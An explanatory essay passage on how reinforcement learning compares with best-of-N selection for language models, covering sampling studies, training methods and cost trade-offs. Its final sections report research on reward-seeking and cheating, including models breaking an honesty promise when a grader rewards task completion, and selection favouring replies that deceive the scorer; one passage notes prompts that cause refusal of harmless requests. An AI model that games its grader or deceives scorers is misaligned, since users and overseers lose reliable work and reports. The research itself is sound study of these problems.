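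*WebGPT* suggests several reasons why selection did better. Best-of-64 used far more compute per question. It could also visit many more websites and judge with hindsight what it had found, an advantage specific to browsing. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation-trained models and best-of-N, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit. Finally, best-of-N doesn't require the careful tuning that RL does.

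Tuning the imitation-trained model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap that OpenAI had originally seen between it and the RL-trained model. Comparing against a badly tuned baseline would therefore overstate how many samples RL is worth. The experiment dates from 2021, and a modern RL run might do considerably better.

Selecting among the RL-trained model's answers was hardly better than selecting among the imitation-trained model's. OpenAI thought this might be because RL and selection optimized the same reward model, and because RL had made the answers less varied, so there was less to choose from. Selection still helped the image model after RL, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%. In that case, the model used for selection was different from the one that had supplied the reward.

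## What RL changes in a model's behavior

Two different effects of RL could produce the same exchange rate. RL might make the model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally, or it might lead the model to answers it almost never gave. In the first case, a developer with a good enough scorer could get the same behavior by selection, but in the second, some of the behavior would be too rare for selection to find.

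### Two hypotheses and a sampling budget

In a strict sense, RL can only reweight. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that standard RL can't reach outputs whose initial probability is exactly zero. But almost every language model has full support, so this excludes practically nothing. To separate the hypotheses in an experiment, we have to choose a sampling budget K:

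- Reweighting: the base model solves nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solves at least once in K samples.
- Expansion: the RL-trained model regularly solves problems that the base model fails K times in a row.

The result depends heavily on K, the number of samples per problem. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing 8 times in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If RL raises that success rate to 90%, the change will usually look like expansion at K = 8 and like reweighting at K = 256. The RL-trained model can also miss a problem by bad luck, so a fair experiment also counts the problems that only the base model solves.

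A narrower version of the reweighting hypothesis, often called sharpening, is that RL mainly makes the base model's most probable outputs more probable. Researchers can test this without training anything.

### Sharpening without a scorer

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from what they call the power distribution:

π_α(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α

With their setting of α = 4, a reply that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. The resulting distribution is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(α − 1) and the base model's own log-probability, ln π₀(y), as the score.

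A more familiar way to sharpen is to lower the temperature, which raises each next token's probability to a power and rescales the results, without accounting for how the reply might continue. Suppose a model opens with "ask" 40% of the time and always continues the same way, and opens with "buy" 60% of the time and continues in one of three equally likely ways. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the "ask" reply a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and each "buy" reply a weight of 0.2² = 0.04, so the model opens with "ask" 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature instead gives the two openings weights of 0.4² and 0.6², so the model opens with "ask" only 31% of the time.

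Sampling exactly from the power distribution is intractable, so Karan and Du approximate it by building the reply in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they rewrite the text from a random point onward and accept or reject the rewrite according to its probability under the base model, repeating this step ten times. The procedure resembles QAlign with the base model's log-probability as the reward, and it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

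They compared it with RL on math problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on math problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

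On MATH-500, power sampling achieved 87% of RL's improvement, and lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%. Power sampling's win over RL on HumanEval is less impressive because the RL training covered only math. With a different base model, Phi-3.5-mini, RL on math lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also kept its outputs varied. With many samples per problem, it solved as many MATH-500 problems as the base model, while the RL-trained model solved fewer.

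### Harder problems

Sharpening is much less effective on AIME. Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling with the same α and number of rewrites per block as Karan and Du, but allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of RL's improvement. This share is lower than Karan and Du's 87% partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens somewhat.

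Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME. The share of replies without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition tends to be very probable once it has started, so a method that favors probable text can get stuck in it. Ten rewrites per block may also be too few for the sampler to get close to the power distribution on long replies. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this method than against sharpening in general.

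The same team then changed the base model's text in other ways to see which changes reproduced RL's improvement. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems:

| Change to the base model's text | Correct with 1 sample | Solved within 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
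| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token where the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The RL-trained model's top token where they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL-trained model on its own | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Starting the reply with "Alright" recovered about a third of RL's improvement by itself, while the hybrid described earlier, which takes about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, recovered 90.5%. Every reply with tokens from the RL-trained model also started with "Alright", so the later tokens account for the remaining 5.2 points of the hybrid's gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so the improvement came mostly from which tokens the RL-trained model chose.

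In a sample of successful replies, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2%. The RL-trained model writes "Wait" 5.7 times per reply, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting it by rule more than halved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL may make the model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, rather than teaching it to pause more often.

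Borrowing tokens also preserved more variety than RL did. Among 16 replies to a problem, the base model had 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7, and the RL-trained model 3.2. With 256 attempts, the base and RL-trained models each solved about 61% of the problems and the hybrid solved 67.5%, although its lead over the base model was not statistically significant. RL's improvement in accuracy may therefore not require its loss of variety.

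### Opening words that trigger reasoning

The opening of a reply can have a much larger effect on easier problems. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, the researchers listed a base model's 20 most probable two-token openings and chose the one that led to the most agreement among its sampled answers. This took 30 training problems and no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Starting every reply this way raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for an RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

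RL made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65% and of Qwen's from 4% to 58%. The base models would have produced them about once in 7 and once in 25 replies, so this part of RL's effect is reweighting that takes few samples to reproduce. A developer can get it without training or extra sampling by supplying the opening.

The openings work because of what followed them in the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data. When the researchers replaced every "okay" in the data with "chicken" and reran a shortened version of midtraining, opening with "Chicken" gave 37% accuracy. Without the replacement, the same opening led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, and accuracy was 2%.

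Openings also affect behavior other than reasoning. Starting Olmo's replies with "I'm sorry" made it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, while starting them with "Okay" and a comma led to more harmful replies. A scorer that favors caution could therefore make replies considerably more cautious just by selecting on their first few words.

### Why sparse changes don't settle the question

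RL's effect is concentrated in a few tokens in other models too. *Sparse but Critical* describes swapping tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it. Inserting about 38 tokens from the first version into each base-model reply, less than 4% of the text, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, which matched the first version's own accuracy. Matching the second version's 44% took about 280 tokens, or 8% of the text. In the other direction, inserting 29 base-model tokens into each of the first version's replies lowered its accuracy to the base model's 8%.

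The RL-trained models usually preferred tokens that the base model also ranked highly. Even where the models differed most, the top choice after RL was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Small changes can still have a large effect on a whole reply, because token probabilities multiply. If the base model gave each of the 38 tokens a probability of one third, it would choose all 38 about once in 10¹⁸ replies. But the base model doesn't need those exact tokens, since many other replies could also be correct. To find out whether selection would have found a solution, we therefore have to count the problems each model solves rather than compare tokens.

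### Finishing, reliability and reach

The broadest count is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who compared 20 released RL-trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from. All 20 started from thinking models, which already write long reasoning before they answer. Each model answered every physics and math problem eight times under a fixed limit on tokens. Yang divides the change in accuracy into three parts:

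- Finishing: the model reaches an answer before the tokens run out more often.
- Reliability: the answers it finishes are right more often.
- Reach: the model solves problems on which its starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models reversed.

Ignoring reach, suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After RL, it finishes 80% and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 48%. Yang would attribute 12 points of the 18-point gain to finishing (0.2 × 0.6) and 6 points to reliability (0.6 × 0.1).

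Suppose that, out of 300 problems, the starting model gets 10 wrong in all eight attempts, and the RL-trained model is right 30% of the time on those 10. Suppose also that the RL-trained model gets 8 wrong in all eight attempts, and the starting model is right 25% of the time on those 8. Reach is then (10 × 0.30 − 8 × 0.25)/300 = (3 − 2)/300, or a third of a percentage point.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this improvement disappears when the starting model has a higher token limit. On the problems where RL helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the RL-trained models scored 68% and their starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Reliability rose for all 16 models whose starting models rarely ran out of tokens, by an average of 3.2 points on physics.

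Reach was at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets and averaged 0.3 on the main physics set. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when given more attempts. Yang also used a language model to find the decisive step in 26 of the RL-trained models' more reliable solutions. Every such step also appeared in the starting models' other attempts, often in ones that later went wrong.

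A model that solves a problem 5% of the time still has a 66% chance of failing on all eight samples, so some apparent reach is just the starting model's bad luck, which the subtraction removes only on average. The definition can also undercount expansion, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model left an attempt unfinished. Problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished account for between a tenth and a third of the total gain. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that RL-trained models had solved. If these problems counted as unsolved, the reach of one model, ProRL v2, would rise to 6.7 points, while the others that Yang rechecked would stay below 2.

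Smaller studies mostly agree with Yang. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a model answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples and was right 23.5% of the time on average, so correct answers were never hard to reach by selection. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports evidence for sharpening, which it calls decisive, but the evidence comes from only 30 problems.

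### Evidence for expansion

The strongest counterexample concerns formal specifications, which precisely define a program's correct outputs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to write specifications in Lean, then trained it further with RL. A specification passed if it compiled, gave the right results on test cases, and satisfied language-model judges.

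| Samples per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 84.3% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

Of the 300 test problems, 33 were solvable within 256 samples only by the RL-trained model and 1 only by the model before RL. This difference is far too lopsided to be chance, so RL expanded the set of problems the model can solve within 256 samples. The gain per sample is still modest. On the published curve, the model before RL solves about 73% of problems within 32 samples, so it needs fewer than 32 samples to match the RL-trained model's solve rate with one.

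Drawing more samples might change this result. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1% on it, and the model before RL still gained 2.7 points the last time its number of samples was doubled. That model had also already been fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate what RL adds to a model without fine-tuning.

The training method may explain why RL did so much more here. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, so a specification that compiled but failed its tests scored higher than one that didn't compile. In 37% of the groups of specification attempts, every attempt failed, so the model would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. With partial credit, it could learn from 88% of those groups. They also trained the model to repair its failed attempts using the compiler's error messages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize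 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that standard RL needs some outside structure to get past problems on which every sample fails.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers another explanation for the conflicting results. If a model has already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, it has little new to learn from RL, which can only refine what it already knows. When the researchers applied RL directly to a pretrained model, it solved more problems both with one sample and with 32. Wang and colleagues used different problems for fine-tuning and RL, which fits this explanation. But 32 samples may be too few to settle the question, since the base models that Yue and colleagues studied sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

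Longer training might also expand a model's reach. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the developers of ProRL, a method for prolonged RL, found that reach kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but plateaued on others. ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, produced two of the five physics solutions that passed Yang's checks. Across the released models, though, the number of training steps was almost uncorrelated with reach.

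RL can also recover facts that a model almost never states. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without any reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RL raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 46%. The trained models correctly answered between 6% and 13% of the test questions whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples before RL.

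RL can't have taught the models these facts, because the training questions didn't contain them. The facts must already have been in the models, with very low probabilities. The difference between the models before and after RL narrowed as the number of samples, K, approached 256, so the same result looks like expansion at K = 128 and mostly like reweighting at a larger K. RL barely helped on SimpleQA, a harder set where the original models were right only about 4% of the time.

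Selection would struggle to produce this improvement in practice. One or two samples after RL were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, but matching that performance without RL required a way to recognize the right answer among the samples. Majority voting gained very little. The RL-trained model needs no scorer when it answers, even for facts that were not in its training questions. Surprisingly, the questions that contributed most to the improvement were ones the model had failed 128 times before training. Training only on these gave 83% of the full improvement, because rare correct answers still turned up during training and RL reinforced them.

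### Larger models and longer tasks

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained mostly on short problems with checkable answers. The labs with the largest RL runs generally keep their starting models private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

The effect of model size is unclear. Yang and colleagues found that the gain in factual recall stayed at roughly 15 points in Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on physics than any smaller one. But the largest model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 under a more lenient grader, which suggests that the starting model had often given right answers in a form the original grader rejected. Larger base models also solve more problems, which leaves fewer for RL to add.

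Task length may matter more than size. In the earlier 100-step derivation, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% raised the success rate from one in 38,000 to 37%. If RL made that improvement, it would be reweighting at any single step, but over the whole task it would count as expansion at any K researchers have tried. The reliability gains Yang measured on short problems could therefore matter much more for an agent that must carry out hundreds of steps. Best-of-N on complete attempts couldn't match such a model, although selection at every step might, given an accurate process verifier and a way to undo mistakes.

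## Training selected behavior into the weights

A developer can train the model on good outputs found by selection, so that it later produces similar ones in a single sample. This turns direct optimization into amortized optimization.

### Imitating best-of-N

The simplest way to train best-of-N behavior into a model's weights is to fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring reply from each batch. With unlimited data, this would reproduce the best-of-N distribution exactly. But when Gui and colleagues tried it, the model barely improved, because a model trained this way learns slowly from limited data. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst reply in each batch.

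Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a reply with score rank u by N·u^(N−1). It therefore raises the log-odds of the best reply in a batch against the worst by (N−1)·(ln u_best − ln u_worst). On average, ln u_best is −1/N and ln u_worst is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), so the average increase is

(N−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

For N = 8, this is about 18.1 nats. BoNBoN trains the model to match this value, which the formula gives without tuning.

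Used alone, this target lets a model widen the gap by making both replies less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tends to go to very long replies. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the first method's objective, which keeps the best replies probable.

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With N = 8, the trained model's dialogue replies beat the base model's about 85% of the time, compared with a theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8 sampling. By win rate, a single reply from the trained model was therefore about as good as the best of six from the base model. DPO and IPO, two standard methods for training on preference pairs, reached similar win rates only by changing the replies much more in other ways, such as nearly doubling their average length. However, the same reward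 model ranked the training replies and judged the results, so the experiment tests how well the trained model imitates selection, not whether the reward model's judgments were right.

### Training for later selection

A developer may also want to use selection on the trained model, and the best model for that can differ from the best model for a single draw. Suppose model A always writes savings advice at the 70th percentile of quality, while model B writes at the 95th percentile 30% of the time and at the 20th percentile otherwise. With one draw, A is much better because B averages 42.5. With best-of-8, B averages about 91 and A stays at 70.

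In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model so that its selected outputs beat the base model's as often as possible when both models use the same selection method. They prove that ordinary RL with a KL penalty can find the best such model if the developer first transforms the reward in the right way.

We can work out what the transformation does for best-of-N. Let F(u) be the share of the new model's replies whose rank among base-model replies is below u. The new model's win rate after selection is then

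1 − ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · F(u)^N du

Moving a little probability from rank u to a slightly higher rank raises the win rate in proportion to N²·u^(N−1)·F(u)^(N−1). At the start of training, F(u) = u, so with N = 4 an improvement at the very top raises the win rate 64 times as much as an equal improvement at the median. Without selection, both improvements raise it by the same amount.

Their training method, CTRL, has three steps:

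1. Convert each score to a rank among the base model's replies to the same prompt.
2. Transform the ranks to suit the selection method. An exponential function is close to optimal for best-of-N.
3. Run ordinary RL with a KL penalty on the transformed ranks.

They also consider an attacker who samples N replies and uses the most harmful one. The transformation for this case gives the most weight to improving the worst replies. Model B would do very badly against this attacker, because at least one of its eight replies would almost always be at the 20th percentile. Compared with methods that ignore selection, CTRL improved win rates after selection by 8–12% for helpfulness under best-of-N and by 4–9% for harmlessness under this attack.

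RL on exactly checkable tasks has a similar problem. It can lower pass@k while raising pass@1, as it did in experiments by Yue and colleagues. *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists several newer methods that train directly on objectives like pass@k.

### Why repetition escapes the exponential cost

Training on selected outputs becomes much more powerful when a developer repeats it. Suppose a model has learned to copy best-of-M perfectly. Drawing N replies from it and keeping the best is equivalent to keeping the best of NM replies from the base model, because each of the N replies is already the best of M. If replies are ranked from 0 to 1 relative to the base model's, one draw from the copy ranks below u with probability u^M, so all N draws rank below u with probability u^(NM).

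Ten rounds of best-of-16 with perfect imitation are therefore equivalent to a single selection among 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, samples. Generating that many samples for one prompt would take 35 years at 1,000 replies per second. The ten rounds need only 160 samples per training prompt and move the model to a KL divergence of 26.7 nats from the original. Each round requires 16 more samples per prompt but multiplies the size of the equivalent single selection by 16, so the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the KL divergence instead of exponentially.

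A set of 160 samples will almost never include an output that the base model produces once in a trillion draws, so a perfect copy would have to assign the right probabilities to outputs that were never sampled. A real model can only do this by generalizing from the winning samples it was trained on, which must therefore share some of the qualities that make the rare output good.

This example has 20 steps, each correct with probability 1/2, as in the earlier result that required all 20 to be correct. Here, a mistake doesn't affect later steps, and the score is the number of correct steps. The table compares a perfect copy of each round's winners with a simpler model that learns only how often the winners get each step right.

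| Rounds of best-of-16 | All 20 steps correct, perfect copy | Steps correct, simpler model | All 20 steps correct, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 1 in 65,536 | 69% | 1 in 1,450 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,096 | 87% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 256 | 98% | 66% |

The simpler model improves faster because it combines correct steps from different selected outputs, while a model that exactly copies the distribution of selected outputs can make any output at most 16 times as likely per round. Generalizing can therefore improve a model faster than exact imitation, but it does so here only because the steps in this example are independent.

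With a pass-or-fail score, the model has almost nothing to learn from on the same task. Even with 10,000 training prompts and 16 samples for each, there is an 86% chance that every sample fails. The 16 samples for each prompt then tie, so the selected ones are ordinary base-model outputs, and training on them changes nothing. More rounds don't help until a sample happens to pass. This is why partial credit mattered so much for the formal specifications in the AUXSPEC experiment. Easier prompts can also help, if what the model learns from them carries over to the hard ones.

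Repeating selection and training also greatly reduces the number of samples needed to exploit a scoring error. In the savings example, where one reply in 1,000 invents a guarantee of profit, best-of-4,096 returned a flawed reply 98% of the time. After three rounds of best-of-16, which use a total of 48 samples per prompt, the trained model produces a flawed reply 98% of the time in a single draw.

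### RL also depends on coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, training can't avoid the inefficiency caused by poor coverage. Their theorem covers algorithms that can sample from the base model and from any policy that training could produce. Such an algorithm must either draw a number of samples proportional to C, the largest factor by which the target policy raises the probability of any response, or obtain scores for at least an eighth of all possible responses. The required number of samples grows with C only up to a limit that depends on the KL penalty and the number of adjustable features.

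The proof uses a single hidden response with a high reward. The algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C draws. Or it can try different parameter settings until one makes the response likely, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features. The 20-step task with partial credit avoids this problem because ordinary outputs contain information about where the good ones are.

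Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses but requests scores only for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. The number of samples still grows with C, but the number of scores doesn't, which is useful when scores come from people or slow checks. The finished policy still needs up to about C base-model draws to produce each response, so the algorithm doesn't fully move the search from inference into training.

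When the algorithm can explore one step at a time, the coverage of single steps can replace the coverage of whole outputs. In the 20-step task, this reduces C from about a million to 2. The result assumes the algorithm can return to any partial text and the model can represent the best policy as a token-by-token rule. All the theorems cover simplified models in which training adjusts only how a fixed set of features affects the output, so they may not apply to a large network whose features also change during training.

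### When training pays for itself

The break-even calculation for the image generator has a general form. If T is the cost of training, U the number of uses, g the cost of generating a reply and s the cost of scoring one, training is cheaper than selection when

T < U · [(N−1)·g + N·s]

Here N is the exchange rate between the trained model and the base model.

Suppose a reply costs $0.002 to generate and $0.0002 to score, and training costs $50,000. With an exchange rate of 16, selection adds $0.0332 per reply, so training pays for itself after about 1.5 million replies. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day would reach that number in 15 days. With an exchange rate of 4, training would pay for itself after about 7.4 million replies, or 74 days. Someone who needs only a single proof would do better to keep sampling.

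Large providers pass these thresholds easily. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the labs' bet on RL, describes training as a one-time cost spread over billions of user sessions. But a developer who changes the objective every week has to recover the cost of each training run within that week.

Another advantage of training for agents is that they need a way to undo or duplicate actions only while they are learning, whereas best-of-N needs one every time it is used. According to the same essay, meeting this need is a serious obstacle even during training. Developers can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a software project, but they can't have a thousand agents try the same checkout on Amazon. They have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labor.

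### What the developer gives up

Once the objective is in the weights, the developer can't change it by replacing the scorer or weaken it by lowering N. They can still use selection on the trained model, but a very different objective may be harder to reach. A model that perfectly copies best-of-16 is 2,048 times less likely than the base model to produce a reply with the base model's median score. If the next objective favors such replies, the developer needs about 2,000 times as many samples to find one. A developer who expects to change objectives should therefore keep the original weights.

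Training can also change behavior that the score doesn't measure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for natural selection. If a trait depends only on the prompt and the output, then

change in average trait = Cov(w, trait)

where w is the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. A trait spreads if the outputs that become more likely tend to have it, whether or not it caused their high scores.

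The equation also applies to best-of-N, with w = N·u^(N−1). Suppose 20% of all replies about savings sound completely certain, but 40% of the replies with scores in the top quarter do. If certainty is otherwise unrelated to the score, best-of-4 raises the share of certain-sounding replies to 32%, even though the scorer never rewards certainty.

Unlike best-of-N, training also changes how the model responds to prompts where nobody is scoring. Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that "another person" had suggested one of the options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half the hints in training were correct, the model followed almost every incorrect hint in a separate test. Best-of-N with the same scorer would have picked a correct answer whenever the samples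 contained one, so it would have counteracted this habit.

### Learning what the grader wants

More worryingly, RL might teach a model to aim for a high score from the grader, the process that evaluates its outputs. Redwood Research explains that training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern reinforced. Working out what the grader will score highly could be such a pattern. In ordinary training, this can be hard to distinguish from doing what the developer intended, because both earn high scores.

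Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measured how much the copies' behavior differed. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but had to break the promise to complete a coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models were checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training.

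| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints also sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, behavior changed comparatively little over the run. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

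The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find it.

One possible explanation for the difference is how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, if training covers 100 equally common environments, a habit that works in only one is useful 1% of the time, while working out what the grader rewards could be useful in all of them. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first. To help test arguments like this one, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

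Tendencies learned in RL can also be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It helped only when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

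RL can also instill good dispositions. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside its training, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. Current models vary a lot in how often they cheat. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the startup Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for models from several other developers.

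### Deception without a disposition to deceive

Best-of-N doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach the model anything about the scorer. But strong selection can still favor outputs that deceive the scorer. In the savings example, it nearly always returned an invented guarantee of profit, which leaves the user no better off than deliberate deception would, even though the model wasn't aiming to deceive anyone.

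Deception that comes from best-of-N selection is easier to correct than a learned disposition, because lowering N or fixing the scorer takes effect on the next prompt. Once developers have trained the model on the selected replies, they would have to retrain it or return to the original weights.

The two problems can occur together, because the base model in a selection system has often already been trained with RL. If RL taught it to write whatever it predicts a grader will reward, many of its candidates may be tailored to the scorer.
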